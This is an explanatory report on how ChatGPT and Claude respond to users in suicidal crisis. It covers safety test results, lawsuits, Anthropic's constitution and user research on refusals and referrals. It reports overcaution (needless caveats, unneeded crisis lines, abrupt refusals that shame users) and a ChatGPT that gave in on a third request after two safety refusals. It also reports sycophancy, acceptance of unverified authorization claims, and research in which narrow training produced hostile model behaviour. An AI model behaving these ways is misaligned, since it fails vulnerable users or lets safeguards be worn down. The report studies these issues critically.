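OpenAI reports that in tests of suicide and self-harm cases, safe replies improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. It doesn't give the starting points, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, which would still leave nearly a third of replies unsafe, or from 70% to about 97%. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

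Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying, because a mistaken summary can affect replies in conversations that contain nothing alarming. OpenAI doesn't say whether users can read or correct their summaries. The time limit makes sense because even an accurate summary can become misleading: someone who was suicidal in March may just be tired in June.

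### A setback in August 2026

OpenAI now also tests its models with software that simulates a distressed user over a long conversation and responds to what the model writes. The score is the percentage of the model's messages that break no safety policy. The self-harm score rose from 81.6% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 96.7% for the June 2026 version of GPT-5.5 Instant.

Scores then fell to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the new default for free users, according to OpenAI's August system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026). In a test conversation with 20 model replies, the drop from 96.7% to 90.1% would mean about two disallowed replies on average, up from about 0.7. The test conversations are deliberately hard, so ordinary users would see far fewer disallowed replies.

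OpenAI released both models anyway. It had seen no increase in undesirable replies in its online experiments, and it promised to investigate why the two kinds of evidence differed. The simulated users may push harder than real ones do, or dangerous conversations may be so rare that only a very large online experiment would reliably detect a real decline.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra, its most capable model at the time, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. Astra was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add excessive caveats, so the improvement doesn't seem to have come from a general increase in caution. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna performed about as well as their predecessors, which suggests they recovered little of what the August models had lost. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page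 lists a further update to both in October.

OpenAI also describes its training differently now. It used varied examples to teach Astra how to think through situations such as signs of a mental health problem, and hoped to develop "judgment that generalizes to new situations." OpenAI still has written standards, but it relies less on anticipating each case.

### The Raine lawsuit

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that spring, sued OpenAI, which they hold responsible for his death. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT encouraged him to seek help.

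The claim that ChatGPT contributed to his death is an allegation, and OpenAI's account is also one party's version of events. OpenAI wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that a California court had coordinated several mental health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding. OpenAI asked readers to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out important circumstances. The same caution should apply to a defendant's filings.

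The company and the family could both be right about how often ChatGPT suggested help. If a user sent 500 messages that showed danger and a chatbot named a crisis line in 50 of its replies, the company could truthfully cite those 50 referrals and the family could cite the 450 replies without one. Neither count covers what else the chatbot wrote, and one harmful reply could matter more than all 50 referrals.

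A large number of referrals can be a sign that a chatbot is responding poorly. If someone has ignored a helpline number nine times, there is little reason to expect them to call after seeing it a tenth time, but a chatbot following a fixed rule would show it again anyway. A counselor would probably ask what was stopping the person from calling, and might then help them think of someone they would be willing to talk to.

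### Sophie Rottenberg's conversations

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025 at 29. Her parents decided not to sue. Instead, her mother, Laura Reiley, gave NPR nearly 1,800 pages of Sophie's conversations with ChatGPT, so the evidence of what ChatGPT wrote is much better than in most such cases. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) carries NPR's account.

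Rottenberg had used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry. When she wrote that she was having suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her six steps, including professional support, a safety plan and the 988 crisis line. Nobody knows whether she contacted 988. Reiley thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore, probably because so much of it was in bullet points.

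This reply included much of what a crisis guideline would require, and it would probably have passed a test for disallowed content alone. But its safety plan consisted of headings and general suggestions. A 988 counselor would have worked through the plan with her, so that it listed her own warning signs and the people she would actually phone.

Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the conversations for NPR, thought ChatGPT had responded to Rottenberg's requests and not necessarily to her state of mind. Whiteside would have discussed the suicidal thoughts first, asking what they had been like that day and what had happened just before the first one. She would also have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. Reiley adds that ChatGPT never assessed how likely her daughter was to attempt suicide.

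An example OpenAI published in October 2025 suggests that the company has fixed part of this problem. In it, ChatGPT replies to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and ends by asking which part feels most frightening. The reply also contains three lists and several headings, which is a lot to read for someone in that state.

ChatGPT also failed to keep to a rule in Rottenberg's conversations, complying with a request the third time she made it after twice refusing on safety grounds. A trained refusal is evidently less firm than a classifier that blocks a message before it reaches the model.

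Reiley also believes that if her daughter hadn't had ChatGPT to talk to, her friends, parents or therapist would have learned more about her distress, and she might still be alive. This is plausible but impossible to check. In an essay reproduced on the blog Up@dawn 2.0 (2025), Reiley writes more cautiously that "Harry said many of the right things" and did not kill her daughter, but made it easier for her to hide the worst. Rottenberg did confide in her parents two months before she died, so ChatGPT had not completely stopped her from talking to other people.

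The case shows that a correct referral can be insufficient, but it can't show how often referrals fail, because people who follow one and recover rarely appear in the news. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a connection to a human trained in assessing suicide risk. Someone given a phone number in a list has to make that connection alone, when they may be least able to.

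### A duty to alert someone

Reiley asks whether a chatbot should have to alert someone. Axios says a human therapist would have had to do so in her daughter's case. A law requiring this would have to specify how sure the company must be before alerting someone, and whom it should alert. Some people would also stop confiding in the chatbot, a drawback Reiley recognizes.

OpenAI has built a voluntary version for adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains the procedure, which began to roll out in May:

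1. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept the role.
2. If an automated system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person. It also suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves.
3. A small team of trained reviewers reads the situation, usually aiming to finish in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief message. It explains in general terms that self-harm came up, asks them to check in and links to advice on how to do so. It includes no part of the conversation.

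Parents who link their account to their teenager's can receive similar alerts.

This design avoids several of the problems with involuntary rescue because the user consents in advance, chooses who will be alerted, and gets a chance to speak first. Human review should remove many false alarms before alerts go out, so the classifier can use a lower threshold than if it sent them by itself. However, an hour is too long when an attempt is already under way, and OpenAI says that the feature doesn't replace emergency services.

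Wilcox calls the feature a small step in the right direction. She points out that a user can switch to an account with no contact, and that a friend who declines the invitation could add to the user's distress. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but didn't say how many people had enrolled or how often it had sent an alert. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the feature reaches many people in danger.

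It might well not have reached Rottenberg. Reiley describes her as deeply ashamed of her illness, and people who are hiding how bad things are have a reason not to enroll. A compulsory alert would cover them only if they kept writing honestly once they knew about it.

Wilcox would prefer a trained person to join the conversation at some point, which would be a true handoff. The main obstacle is the number of users who would need one. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, so its 0.15% estimate would mean about 1.8 million users a week worldwide with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The 988 Lifeline has averaged somewhat more than 100,000 contacts a week since 2022. If only a tenth of those users were in the United States, sending them all to 988 would more than double its workload. OpenAI would have to hire counselors, pay for more at 988, or find a way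 to choose which users most need a human.

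## Claude and Anthropic's case for judgment over rules

OpenAI wrote detailed standards for responding to distress and later began training its models to use judgment as well. Anthropic, which makes Claude, favors judgment over rules. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, a long document that explains how Claude should behave and why. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and treats it as the final authority on Claude's values and behavior.

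### The argument for judgment

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, acknowledge that rules have real advantages. People can see in advance what a rule requires and can tell afterwards whether the model broke it. A rule doesn't rely on the model's good sense, and it makes the model harder to manipulate. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment anyway, for reasons that come down to four premises:

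1. Rules can't anticipate every situation, and a model that follows one rigidly may defeat the rule's own purpose.
2. Claude is capable enough to handle such situations once it understands what matters in them, much as an experienced professional can work without a checklist.
3. Training a model on even a narrow behavior often changes its broader picture of what kind of entity it is.
4. A model trained on an unexplained rule that sometimes works against users may therefore pick up a bad trait.

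They conclude that Claude should rely mostly on judgment, along with a small set of rules whose reasons it understands.

Anthropic gives "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a risky rule. It worries that if Claude learned to follow this rule even when doing so wasn't in the user's interest, Claude might come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself" than about what the user needs.

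The first two premises are about what happens in a single conversation, and the last two are about what training does to the model. The two pairs need separate evidence, because a rule could serve nearly every user well and still be bad to train on, or annoy many users and leave the model's character unchanged.

### Bad outcomes in single conversations

Conversations in which the example rule gives a poor result are easy to find. Askell and colleagues describe someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. They suggest that Claude could point out that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time, and that the person's grief reflects how much they cared, rather than simply claim that nothing could have been done. Under the rule, Claude would also have to recommend a professional, which most grieving pet owners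 don't need.

But this rule is easy to criticize because "emotional topics" covers a huge range of conversations. Under the invented figures used earlier for a helpline link, showing the link is worthwhile when more than 1% of the people who see it are in danger. People who say they intend to end their lives probably meet that threshold as a group, but people who bring up any emotional topic probably don't. The first premise is therefore a good argument against a broad trigger but a much weaker one against a narrow trigger.

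Judgment also has to do better than the rule in the cases where the rule fails. For the five-in-the-morning message, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to consider what the user wants right now, what they ultimately want to achieve, and their wellbeing. They also suggest imagining 1,000 people sending the same message, because Claude's way of answering works more like a policy than a single choice. If 20 of the 1,000 are in danger, a reply that drafts the email and asks directly about suicide takes the other 980 a few extra seconds to read. This exercise makes judgment look a lot like a rule, except that the model has to work out the rule each time and may not always reach the same one.

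### What a rule might teach the model

The claim about training is more unusual. Teaching a model one habit can change others, because training adjusts many of the same numbers that produce all of its other replies instead of storing the habit as a separate instruction. Askell and colleagues describe the effect on Claude's self-image as their "present understanding" and cite no study for it.

There is good evidence that narrow training can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The code was the same, so the apparent reason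 for writing it seems to have made the difference.

This supports the third premise, but the fourth needs more evidence, because suggesting a therapist to someone who doesn't need one is at worst tiresome, while secretly giving someone dangerous code is a betrayal. A model trained on the professional-help rule might also learn a good trait, such as wanting people to have support from other humans. Researchers could test the fourth premise by training two copies of a model on the same referrals, including the reasons and exceptions for only one copy, and then comparing the two on unrelated tasks. If Askell and colleagues are right, the copy trained without reasons should be more defensive when, for instance, someone asks about a tax return.

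Even if they are right, their argument supports explaining the rule during training, which Anthropic says it tries to do, or putting the rule outside the model, rather than having no rule. If separate software shows a helpline number, the model doesn't have to learn the habit of showing it.

### Three conditions for a rule

Askell and colleagues give three conditions under which rules make the most sense. A suicidal crisis meets all three to some extent, but each condition supports setting a rule for a different part of the reply.

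*Severe errors.* Rules are better when mistakes are so severe that people need to be able to predict and check what the model will do. A crisis plainly qualifies, since a missed escalation can end in a death. This is a strong reason to require the model to tell the person where to get help, which prevents the worst mistake and has little downside. It is a weaker reason to script the rest of the reply, since an approved sentence can also be wrong for the person receiving it.

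*Unreliable judgment.* Rules are also better when there is reason to doubt the model's judgment, as there is in crisis conversations. The health chatbots that Mittal and colleagues tested backed down when users made light of their symptoms, and ChatGPT gave in to Sophie Rottenberg's third request after refusing twice. Claude did much worse in long conversations than on single messages, as described below. A model's judgment can also get worse from one release to the next, so a company can't assume that last year's good results still hold.

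*Openings for manipulation.* A firm commitment helps when flexibility would give people a reason to manipulate the model. Someone looking for dangerous information may try one story after another until one works, but has no reason to try if no story can change the refusal. Hardly anyone would trick Claude into naming a helpline, so this third condition supports a rule about what Claude withholds but has little bearing on referrals.

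None of the conditions gives much reason to script how Claude asks about suicide, how warmly it replies or whether it helps with the email.

### What operators and users can't switch off

Anthropic does have seven absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints, but none of them is about suicide. They cover matters such as mass-casualty weapons, attacks on power grids and child sexual abuse material.

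Hard constraints restrict what Claude does and never require it to act, so Claude can always satisfy all of them by refusing. A duty to refer someone to help is different, because a chatbot breaks it by refusing to answer.

Anthropic lists some things Claude should do by default whatever an operator's instructions are, while other behaviors are easier to change. One is to always refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a human life is at risk, even if Claude can't go into more detail.

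| Default behavior | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Refer to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk | Operators can't |
| Follow safe messaging guidelines on suicide and self-harm | Operators can turn it off, for example in a tool for medical providers |
| Suggest professional help with personal struggles | Users can turn it off, for example if they just want to vent, unless there are signs of risk |

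Safe messaging guidelines are expert rules on how to speak about suicide without increasing the risk. The last row is a softer version of the rule that Askell and colleagues criticize. Claude normally suggests professional help, but users can stop these suggestions by saying they don't want to hear about therapy.

Suppose an airline uses Claude for customer service and tells it not to discuss emotionally difficult topics. Askell and colleagues think Claude should follow this instruction because a business could easily have a legitimate reason for it. If a passenger changing a flight writes that they plan to end their life tonight, Claude can still decline to discuss it at length. But it has to tell the passenger where to get urgent help, and it should be willing to say what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

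This is a low minimum, since one sentence with an emergency number would satisfy it and Claude could then go back to the flight. The duty also depends on Claude recognizing that a life is at risk, which it might not do from an indirect message such as the five-in-the-morning one. Claude therefore still needs judgment about when to act, even though the action is mandatory.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, and this too has a fixed rule. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Claude won't end a conversation if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or others. Character.AI made the opposite choice when it halted chats that contained certain words.

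### The nurse who asks about medication

Askell and colleagues discuss a case in which the manipulation condition matters. A user says they are a nurse who will sometimes ask about the dangers of medications, and that it's important for Claude to answer. Claude can't check whether the user is a nurse. Refusing may fail a professional who needs the information, but answering may give someone at risk the means to hurt themselves. Askell and colleagues recommend that Claude's response depend on where the conversation takes place.

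| Setting | What Claude should do |
|---|---|
| No instructions from an operator | Probably answer clearly, perhaps with a caution, since the user is likely to be a developer testing the model |
| Operator warns that users may be emotionally vulnerable | Probably decline |
| Operator says Claude assists medical teams in intensive care | Be more willing to answer |
| Customer service or coding assistant | Hesitate, and suggest a better source |
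| General assistant | Probably answer, and perhaps add a message about safety and mental health |

Most of these recommendations are sensible. An operator knows more about its users than Claude can learn from one message, and few users of an intensive care unit's software falsely claim to be nurses.

The general assistant is the difficult one. Imagine 1,000 people sending this message, and suppose that answering someone at risk does 499 times as much harm as answering a real nurse does good. If *q* is the share of senders at risk, answering is worthwhile on average only when

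1 − *q* > 499*q*,

which means that *q* must be below 1 in 500. No more than one of the 1,000 senders could be at risk. If the harm were only 99 times the benefit, the limit would be 1 in 100. Nobody knows the true share, but people who ask a general assistant about the dangers of medication are probably more likely to be at risk than its average user.

If the information is easy to find elsewhere, Claude's answer adds less to the danger, which Askell and colleagues count in favor of answering. But a nurse can also find it elsewhere, so a refusal does less harm too. The value of *q* can change as well. Once people learn that claiming to be a nurse works, more people at risk will claim it, which is the risk described in the manipulation condition.

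Claude may also be getting easier to persuade. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than the earlier Opus 5. That result comes from an automated audit of many kinds of behavior, not a test about suicide, but the nurse's claim is of the same kind. A company could reasonably decide that its general assistant should refuse to give anyone the most dangerous details and leave the rest to judgment.

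### The banner

Askell and colleagues note that Claude needn't act as though it were the last line of defense, because Anthropic and operators can have their own safeguards. The main safeguard for suicide is a classifier that scans conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app. When it flags a conversation, a banner offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline to call, or resources for the user's country.

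Anthropic gets these resources from ThroughLine, which maintains a verified network of services in more than 170 countries. A user in the United States sees 988, and one in the UK sees the Samaritans. The banner appears whatever Claude writes, so users get a helpline number by rule while Claude tailors the conversation to them.

The trigger for the crisis banner is deliberately broad. Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm also covers stories centered on these themes and requests for advice on helping someone else. A novelist will therefore sometimes see a crisis line they don't need, and so will a worried brother, though he might pass the number on. These false alarms do little harm because the user can ignore the banner.

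The banner also avoids the danger that Askell and colleagues see in training Claude on a rule. Anthropic can show a helpline in every flagged conversation without teaching Claude to recommend one every time. If their theory of generalization is correct, the banner is a better place for a fixed referral than Claude's training.

However, the protocol describes this detection only for Anthropic's own consumer app. A business that builds a support chatbot on Claude can't count on the banner and would need its own classifier. The protocol also doesn't report how many flags are wrong, how many people in danger the classifier misses, or how many people use the services in the banner.

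### How Claude has performed

*Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the constitution, concedes that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. A month earlier, in December 2025, Anthropic had published three kinds of test on suicide and self-harm. The models tested are now old, but the tests show where their judgment was weakest.

The first test used single messages. Some showed clear risk, some were ambiguous, and some were harmless, such as questions about research on prevention. The second used longer conversations and checked, among other things, whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. For the third, Anthropic had newer models pick up real conversations partway through, after older Claude models had sometimes responded badly. Users had shared these conversations through a feedback button. Changing course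 is hard for a model in this position because it treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them.

| Share of appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

On single messages, Opus 4.1, the oldest model, was almost as good as Opus 4.5, the newest. In longer conversations, Opus 4.1 failed 44% of the time and Opus 4.5 failed 14%. A company that tested only single messages would have thought Opus 4.1 needed little improvement.

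These scores don't show which mistakes the models made. In a longer conversation, a model could fail by sharing too much, or by pushing resources on someone who had already declined them. Anthropic reports that its models refused harmless single messages less than 0.1% of the time, but that rate doesn't include other kinds of excessive caution, such as adding a needless crisis line to an answer.

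A similar test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The models continued older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which users could find excessive, and had reduced the pushback in Opus. The conversations were a broad sample, and many may have needed no correction. Still, the trade-off matters in emotional support, where a warm model may too easily agree with a user who writes that everyone would have an easier week without them.

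Progress since then has been uneven. In June 2026, Anthropic reported some regressions in how its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely addressed the regressions by changing Claude.ai's *system prompt*, the instructions that Claude receives before every conversation, and was working on a training fix for later models.

In September, Anthropic reported mixed overall results for Mythos 5.1 on its safety tests, which cover far more than suicide. The model rarely refused harmless requests, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In longer conversations, it did about as well as Mythos 5. The safety instructions in Claude.ai's system prompt again improved its handling of harmful requests.

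These repairs suggest that Claude's judgment still benefits from fairly specific guidance, much as GPT-4's did in the trial with Afghan women. They also mean results can differ between products. Anthropic ran its December tests without the system prompt, so the models may have done better on Claude.ai. A business that builds on Claude writes its own instructions, and if these don't mention distress, its users may get responses closer to those of the model without a system prompt.

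Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside review, found that Claude had meaningful safety strengths and rated its overall risk as moderate, better than the "unacceptable" rating that Wysa and Youper received. The review mainly covered risks to teenagers, whom Anthropic doesn't allow on Claude.ai.

### Objections to relying on judgment

Askell and colleagues concede that judgment is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate. Both drawbacks are serious in a crisis. Someone deciding whether to confide in Claude can't find out beforehand exactly how it will respond, whereas a Trans Lifeline operator can tell a caller in one sentence when the hotline would contact the authorities. Anyone can count how often a chatbot referred users to a crisis line when a rule required it, but deciding whether it used good judgment takes expert raters, who often disagree.

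The constitution doesn't help users much with this. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read and chose precision over accessibility. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that Anthropic should have written a more usable version if the public can't easily use this one. Anthropic's announcement includes a summary, which partly answers his objection. A person in distress would still get more help from a few plain sentences on what happens when they mention suicide, including whether anyone else will read the conversation.

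A more basic objection is that Claude isn't accountable. *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, a critique from the Integrity Institute by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, disputes the comparison with senior professionals. Society trusts professionals to use discretion partly because they hold licenses, can lose their jobs, and can be sued over bad decisions, while Claude has nothing comparable to lose. Wimmer and colleagues add that saying Claude "decided" something can obscure that Anthropic built and released it.

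This is a good objection to the comparison, but it doesn't show that rules are better, since a keyword filter has no license either. The company can be accountable in both cases, and families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI to hold them responsible. But a family or regulator can more easily prove that a company broke a published rule than that its model showed poor judgment. Companies that rely on judgment could make up for this by publishing their test results and investigating serious failures, as 988 does when a supervisor reviews each emergency dispatch.

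Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that a model has judgment, since it produces text from statistical patterns and doesn't reason as people do. They compare the issue to autonomous weapons, which some people would reject even if they were perfectly reliable, because they think a machine shouldn't decide to kill. Sending police to someone's home without human review might raise a similar concern, but choosing how to word a question about an email doesn't seem to.

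For most choices in a supportive conversation, the quality of the reply matters to the user, whatever produced it. Anthropic can therefore test its case for judgment by measuring how good Claude's replies are, but the evidence so far is incomplete. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's assessment that Mythos 5.2 shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in biology research, such as citing papers of only superficial relevance. Emotional support requires other skills, so Claude could be better or worse at it. A direct test would give Claude and experienced crisis counselors the same ambiguous conversations and have clinicians rate the replies without knowing who wrote them.

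## What people in distress say about refusals and referrals

Clinicians can judge whether a reply follows good practice, but they cannot tell whether the person who received it would have called anyone for help. Researchers have begun asking people who turn to chatbots when they are struggling about their experiences. Their answers help explain why people ignore referrals, but provide much less evidence about what keeps people safe.

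### When a chatbot recommends a helpline

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* surveyed 53 US adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. Each survey respondent described their most memorable such conversation and what they did next.

None of them reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended one. But 60% took some other step that the researchers considered positive: 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care, and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. One respondent became calm enough during the chat to call their regular therapist in the morning.

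The absence of helpline calls doesn't show that recommending a helpline is useless. The researchers don't report how many respondents received the recommendation. If 15 did, zero calls would still be compatible with a true call rate as high as 18%, which would make the one-line recommendation well worth including. Only four respondents described active suicidal ideation. Many of the others were upset about a conflict or a loss, and talking to a friend may have helped them more than calling 988. Since 79% were satisfied with the conversation they described, the survey may also have missed many people who had bad experiences with a chatbot.

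The researchers recommend "bridge conversations," in which the chatbot helps the user choose one person to approach, work out what to say and perhaps practice saying it. They think many people who write to a chatbot in a crisis are considering getting help but aren't yet ready to contact anyone. The researchers acknowledge that the approach may be unsuitable when someone needs help immediately, and they didn't test whether it works.

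### Why people choose a chatbot over a person

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults who had experienced mental health problems and used AI for emotional support in the past year. About half had wished they were dead or thought about killing themselves during that year. 71% were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both, so lack of access to professional care probably wasn't the main reason most of them confided in a chatbot.

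The table lists some of the reasons they gave. The last column combines suggestions from Varadarajan and colleagues with basic facts about helplines.

| Reason for using AI instead of a person | Share | What a chatbot could do |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't want to burden or worry anyone | 62% | Help write a small request to someone the user trusts |
| Feared judgment or misunderstanding | 53% | Help rehearse what to say |
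| Couldn't afford professional help | 31% | Explain that 988 is free |
| Didn't think the problem was serious enough | 28% | Explain that 988 also talks to people who aren't suicidal |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21% | Ask what they fear and explain what contact would involve |

A company can write the answers about cost and seriousness in advance, because they are the same for everyone. Fear of the consequences usually needs a tailored reply. One participant worried that nobody would watch their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease, if they were admitted to a hospital. A standard message about 988 wouldn't help with that, but a chatbot could ask who might stay with him.

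Some people also have specific fears about helplines. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, interviewed a user who worried that calling 988 could bring police to the door. She had also felt that 988 invaded her privacy when it checked her location. Reassuring her honestly is hard because 988 rarely sends emergency services but sometimes does so without consent when the danger seems immediate. A chatbot that said only that this is rare would mislead the people in the most danger.

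Suggesting that someone contact a friend may be more productive than suggesting a professional. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 89% of participants had received a suggestion to seek professional or crisis support, and most of them approved of it. Those who received it more often weren't detectably more likely to report contacting a professional (the odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no association). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted.

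This finding is a good reason to test suggestions about friends, but it doesn't show that they work. Someone with a supportive sister is more likely to mention her, which gives the chatbot a reason to suggest her, and is also more likely to call her anyway. The estimate for professional referrals is also imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86), so a useful effect remains possible. A chatbot also needs to ask before it recommends anyone, because a person's only source of support may be the problem, as it was for one respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* who had only a boyfriend to turn to.

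### A refusal from beginning to end

Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They count even a polite change of subject as a refusal if it fails to meet the user's expectations. They divide the experience of being refused into five stages, starting before the refusal.

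| Stage | What one user described | What participants suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Saw ChatGPT as a friend who should discuss anything | Explain the limits before people confide |
| Trigger | Mentioned that alcohol tired him more as he aged, and the chatbot told him to see a doctor | Ask what the user means first |
| Wording | Felt shame when the chatbot called a topic inappropriate | Attribute the refusal to the system's limits |
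| Referral | Felt "infantilized" by obvious advice | Offer a choice, such as 988 or a text line |
| Aftermath | Switched to another chatbot | Follow up on whether the user contacted anyone |

Softer wording isn't always better. The user who felt ashamed also came to prefer blunt refusals, because she could at least tell that something she wrote had triggered a rule. When the chatbot steered her away gently, she found it harder to know what was happening and began to distrust the chatbot that had supported her.

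Therapists deal with the first stage by warning people. One professional tells all her patients that she will have to act if she becomes very concerned that they will kill themselves. A chatbot could give a similar warning in approved wording. The last stage is harder for a chatbot to copy. Another professional said that patients often feel betrayed when she has to escalate, but that she can hope to rebuild their trust afterwards. A chatbot may never get that chance if the user closes the app.

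In the survey, participants rated example refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals gave an average of 4.07 and users 3.64, so neither group found them especially helpful or harmful. The 0.43-point gap is weak evidence that the groups disagree, because its standard error is about 0.5 if each person counts once. The groups may also have rated different refusals, because users saw examples that matched their own use of chatbots while professionals saw a random selection. Most of the examples came from bad experiences described in the news or on Reddit, and only 13 of the 32 users had encountered a refusal themselves.

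Across both groups, participants expected the long-term effects of refusals (4.07) to be better than the short-term ones (3.49). This fits the experience of one user, who was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it had been right. He also considered himself lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis center.

### Could an abrupt refusal do harm?

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, propose the term *abrupt refusal secondary harm* for the psychological harm that might occur when a chatbot's safety rules suddenly end an emotionally charged conversation. The harm is secondary because it comes from the safeguard, not from the person's original problem.

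Ni and Yang describe someone who confides in a chatbot and starts to feel understood, until a safety rule replaces the warm replies with a scripted message. In their account, the person experiences this as rejection, feels ashamed or abandoned, and becomes less willing to seek help from anyone. They compare this to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which the profession considers unethical.

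We have very little evidence so far of what people in distress say about refusals and referrals. Ni and Yang present one anonymized social media post by a user whose conversation was interrupted by a safety warning, along with earlier reports of people who found such interruptions unpleasant or upsetting. They say they aren't making definitive causal claims. Ni discloses founding an organization that explores the use of AI in mental health.

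Safety rules tend to take effect when people are already getting worse, so more reports of distress after refusals wouldn't show whether the refusals caused it. Researchers would need to compare similar people who trigger the same rule but receive different responses. One group could get a helpline number and an abrupt end to the conversation. A second could get the number, an explanation and a chance to respond before the conversation ends. A third could get the number and keep talking. Comparing the three would help separate the effect of ending the conversation from the effect of ending it abruptly.

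The researchers could then ask how distressed people felt, whether they contacted anyone in the following week and whether they would confide in a chatbot again. If 10% of one group and 13% of another contacted someone, a trial would need about 1,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large AI company could recruit that many, although it would have to follow up with them after the chat.

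Ni and Yang suggest a gentler procedure in which the chatbot acknowledges the person's feelings, explains the rule in plain language, offers two to four safe options and helps plan the next step. They want randomized trials to check whether these steps also prolong dangerous conversations. That is a real risk, since each additional reply could be harmful. If each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful, five more would add a risk of about 5%. A company could reasonably add a single approved sentence explaining the refusal before the trials are done, since this would avoid most of the risk.

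### Who wants an immediate handoff

Varadarajan and colleagues asked their participants to imagine someone telling a chatbot that they were thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wanted to. Participants ranked six replies from most appropriate (1) to least appropriate (6). Three of the replies put resources or a human first:

- Show standard crisis resources immediately.
- Acknowledge the person, then show standard crisis resources.
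- Connect the person to a human immediately.

The other three put conversation first:

- Ask a few questions about safety and context, then give tailored resources or next steps.
- Ask what kind of help the person wants, and stay with them while offering options.
- Keep talking, and give resources only if the person asks or immediate danger becomes clear.

The researchers calculated a preference score for each participant:

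*score = average rank of the conversation replies − average rank of the resource and handoff replies*.

Because 1 is the best rank, a positive score means the person preferred the replies with resources and handoff. Scores can range from −3 to +3, and someone who ranks those three replies in the top three scores +3.

The people for whom escalation might matter most were the least inclined to favor it. Participants with no suicidal ideation in the past year averaged +1.30, compared with +0.54 for those with any ideation and +0.07 for those with two or more markers of risk.

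A score near zero means that people at high risk had, on average, almost no preference between the two kinds of reply, not that they reject crisis resources. Some individuals may have felt strongly in either direction. The score also combines a helpline number with a direct transfer to a stranger. Suppose someone ranks "acknowledge, then show resources" first, "show resources immediately" fourth and "connect to a human" last. Their score is −0.33, which appears to favor conversation, even though their top choice includes a helpline. The decline could therefore reflect fear of being transferred more than dislike of phone numbers.

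Participants were divided about the handoff. 21.8% ranked it first and 24.8% ranked it last, compared with about 17% for each position if the rankings were random. Across the whole sample, the favorite reply acknowledged the person and then showed standard resources. A company could satisfy many of these people by adding an optional button that connects the user to a human.

The question is also limited because participants judged what was appropriate for an imagined person, which may differ from what they would want for themselves or how they would react in a crisis.

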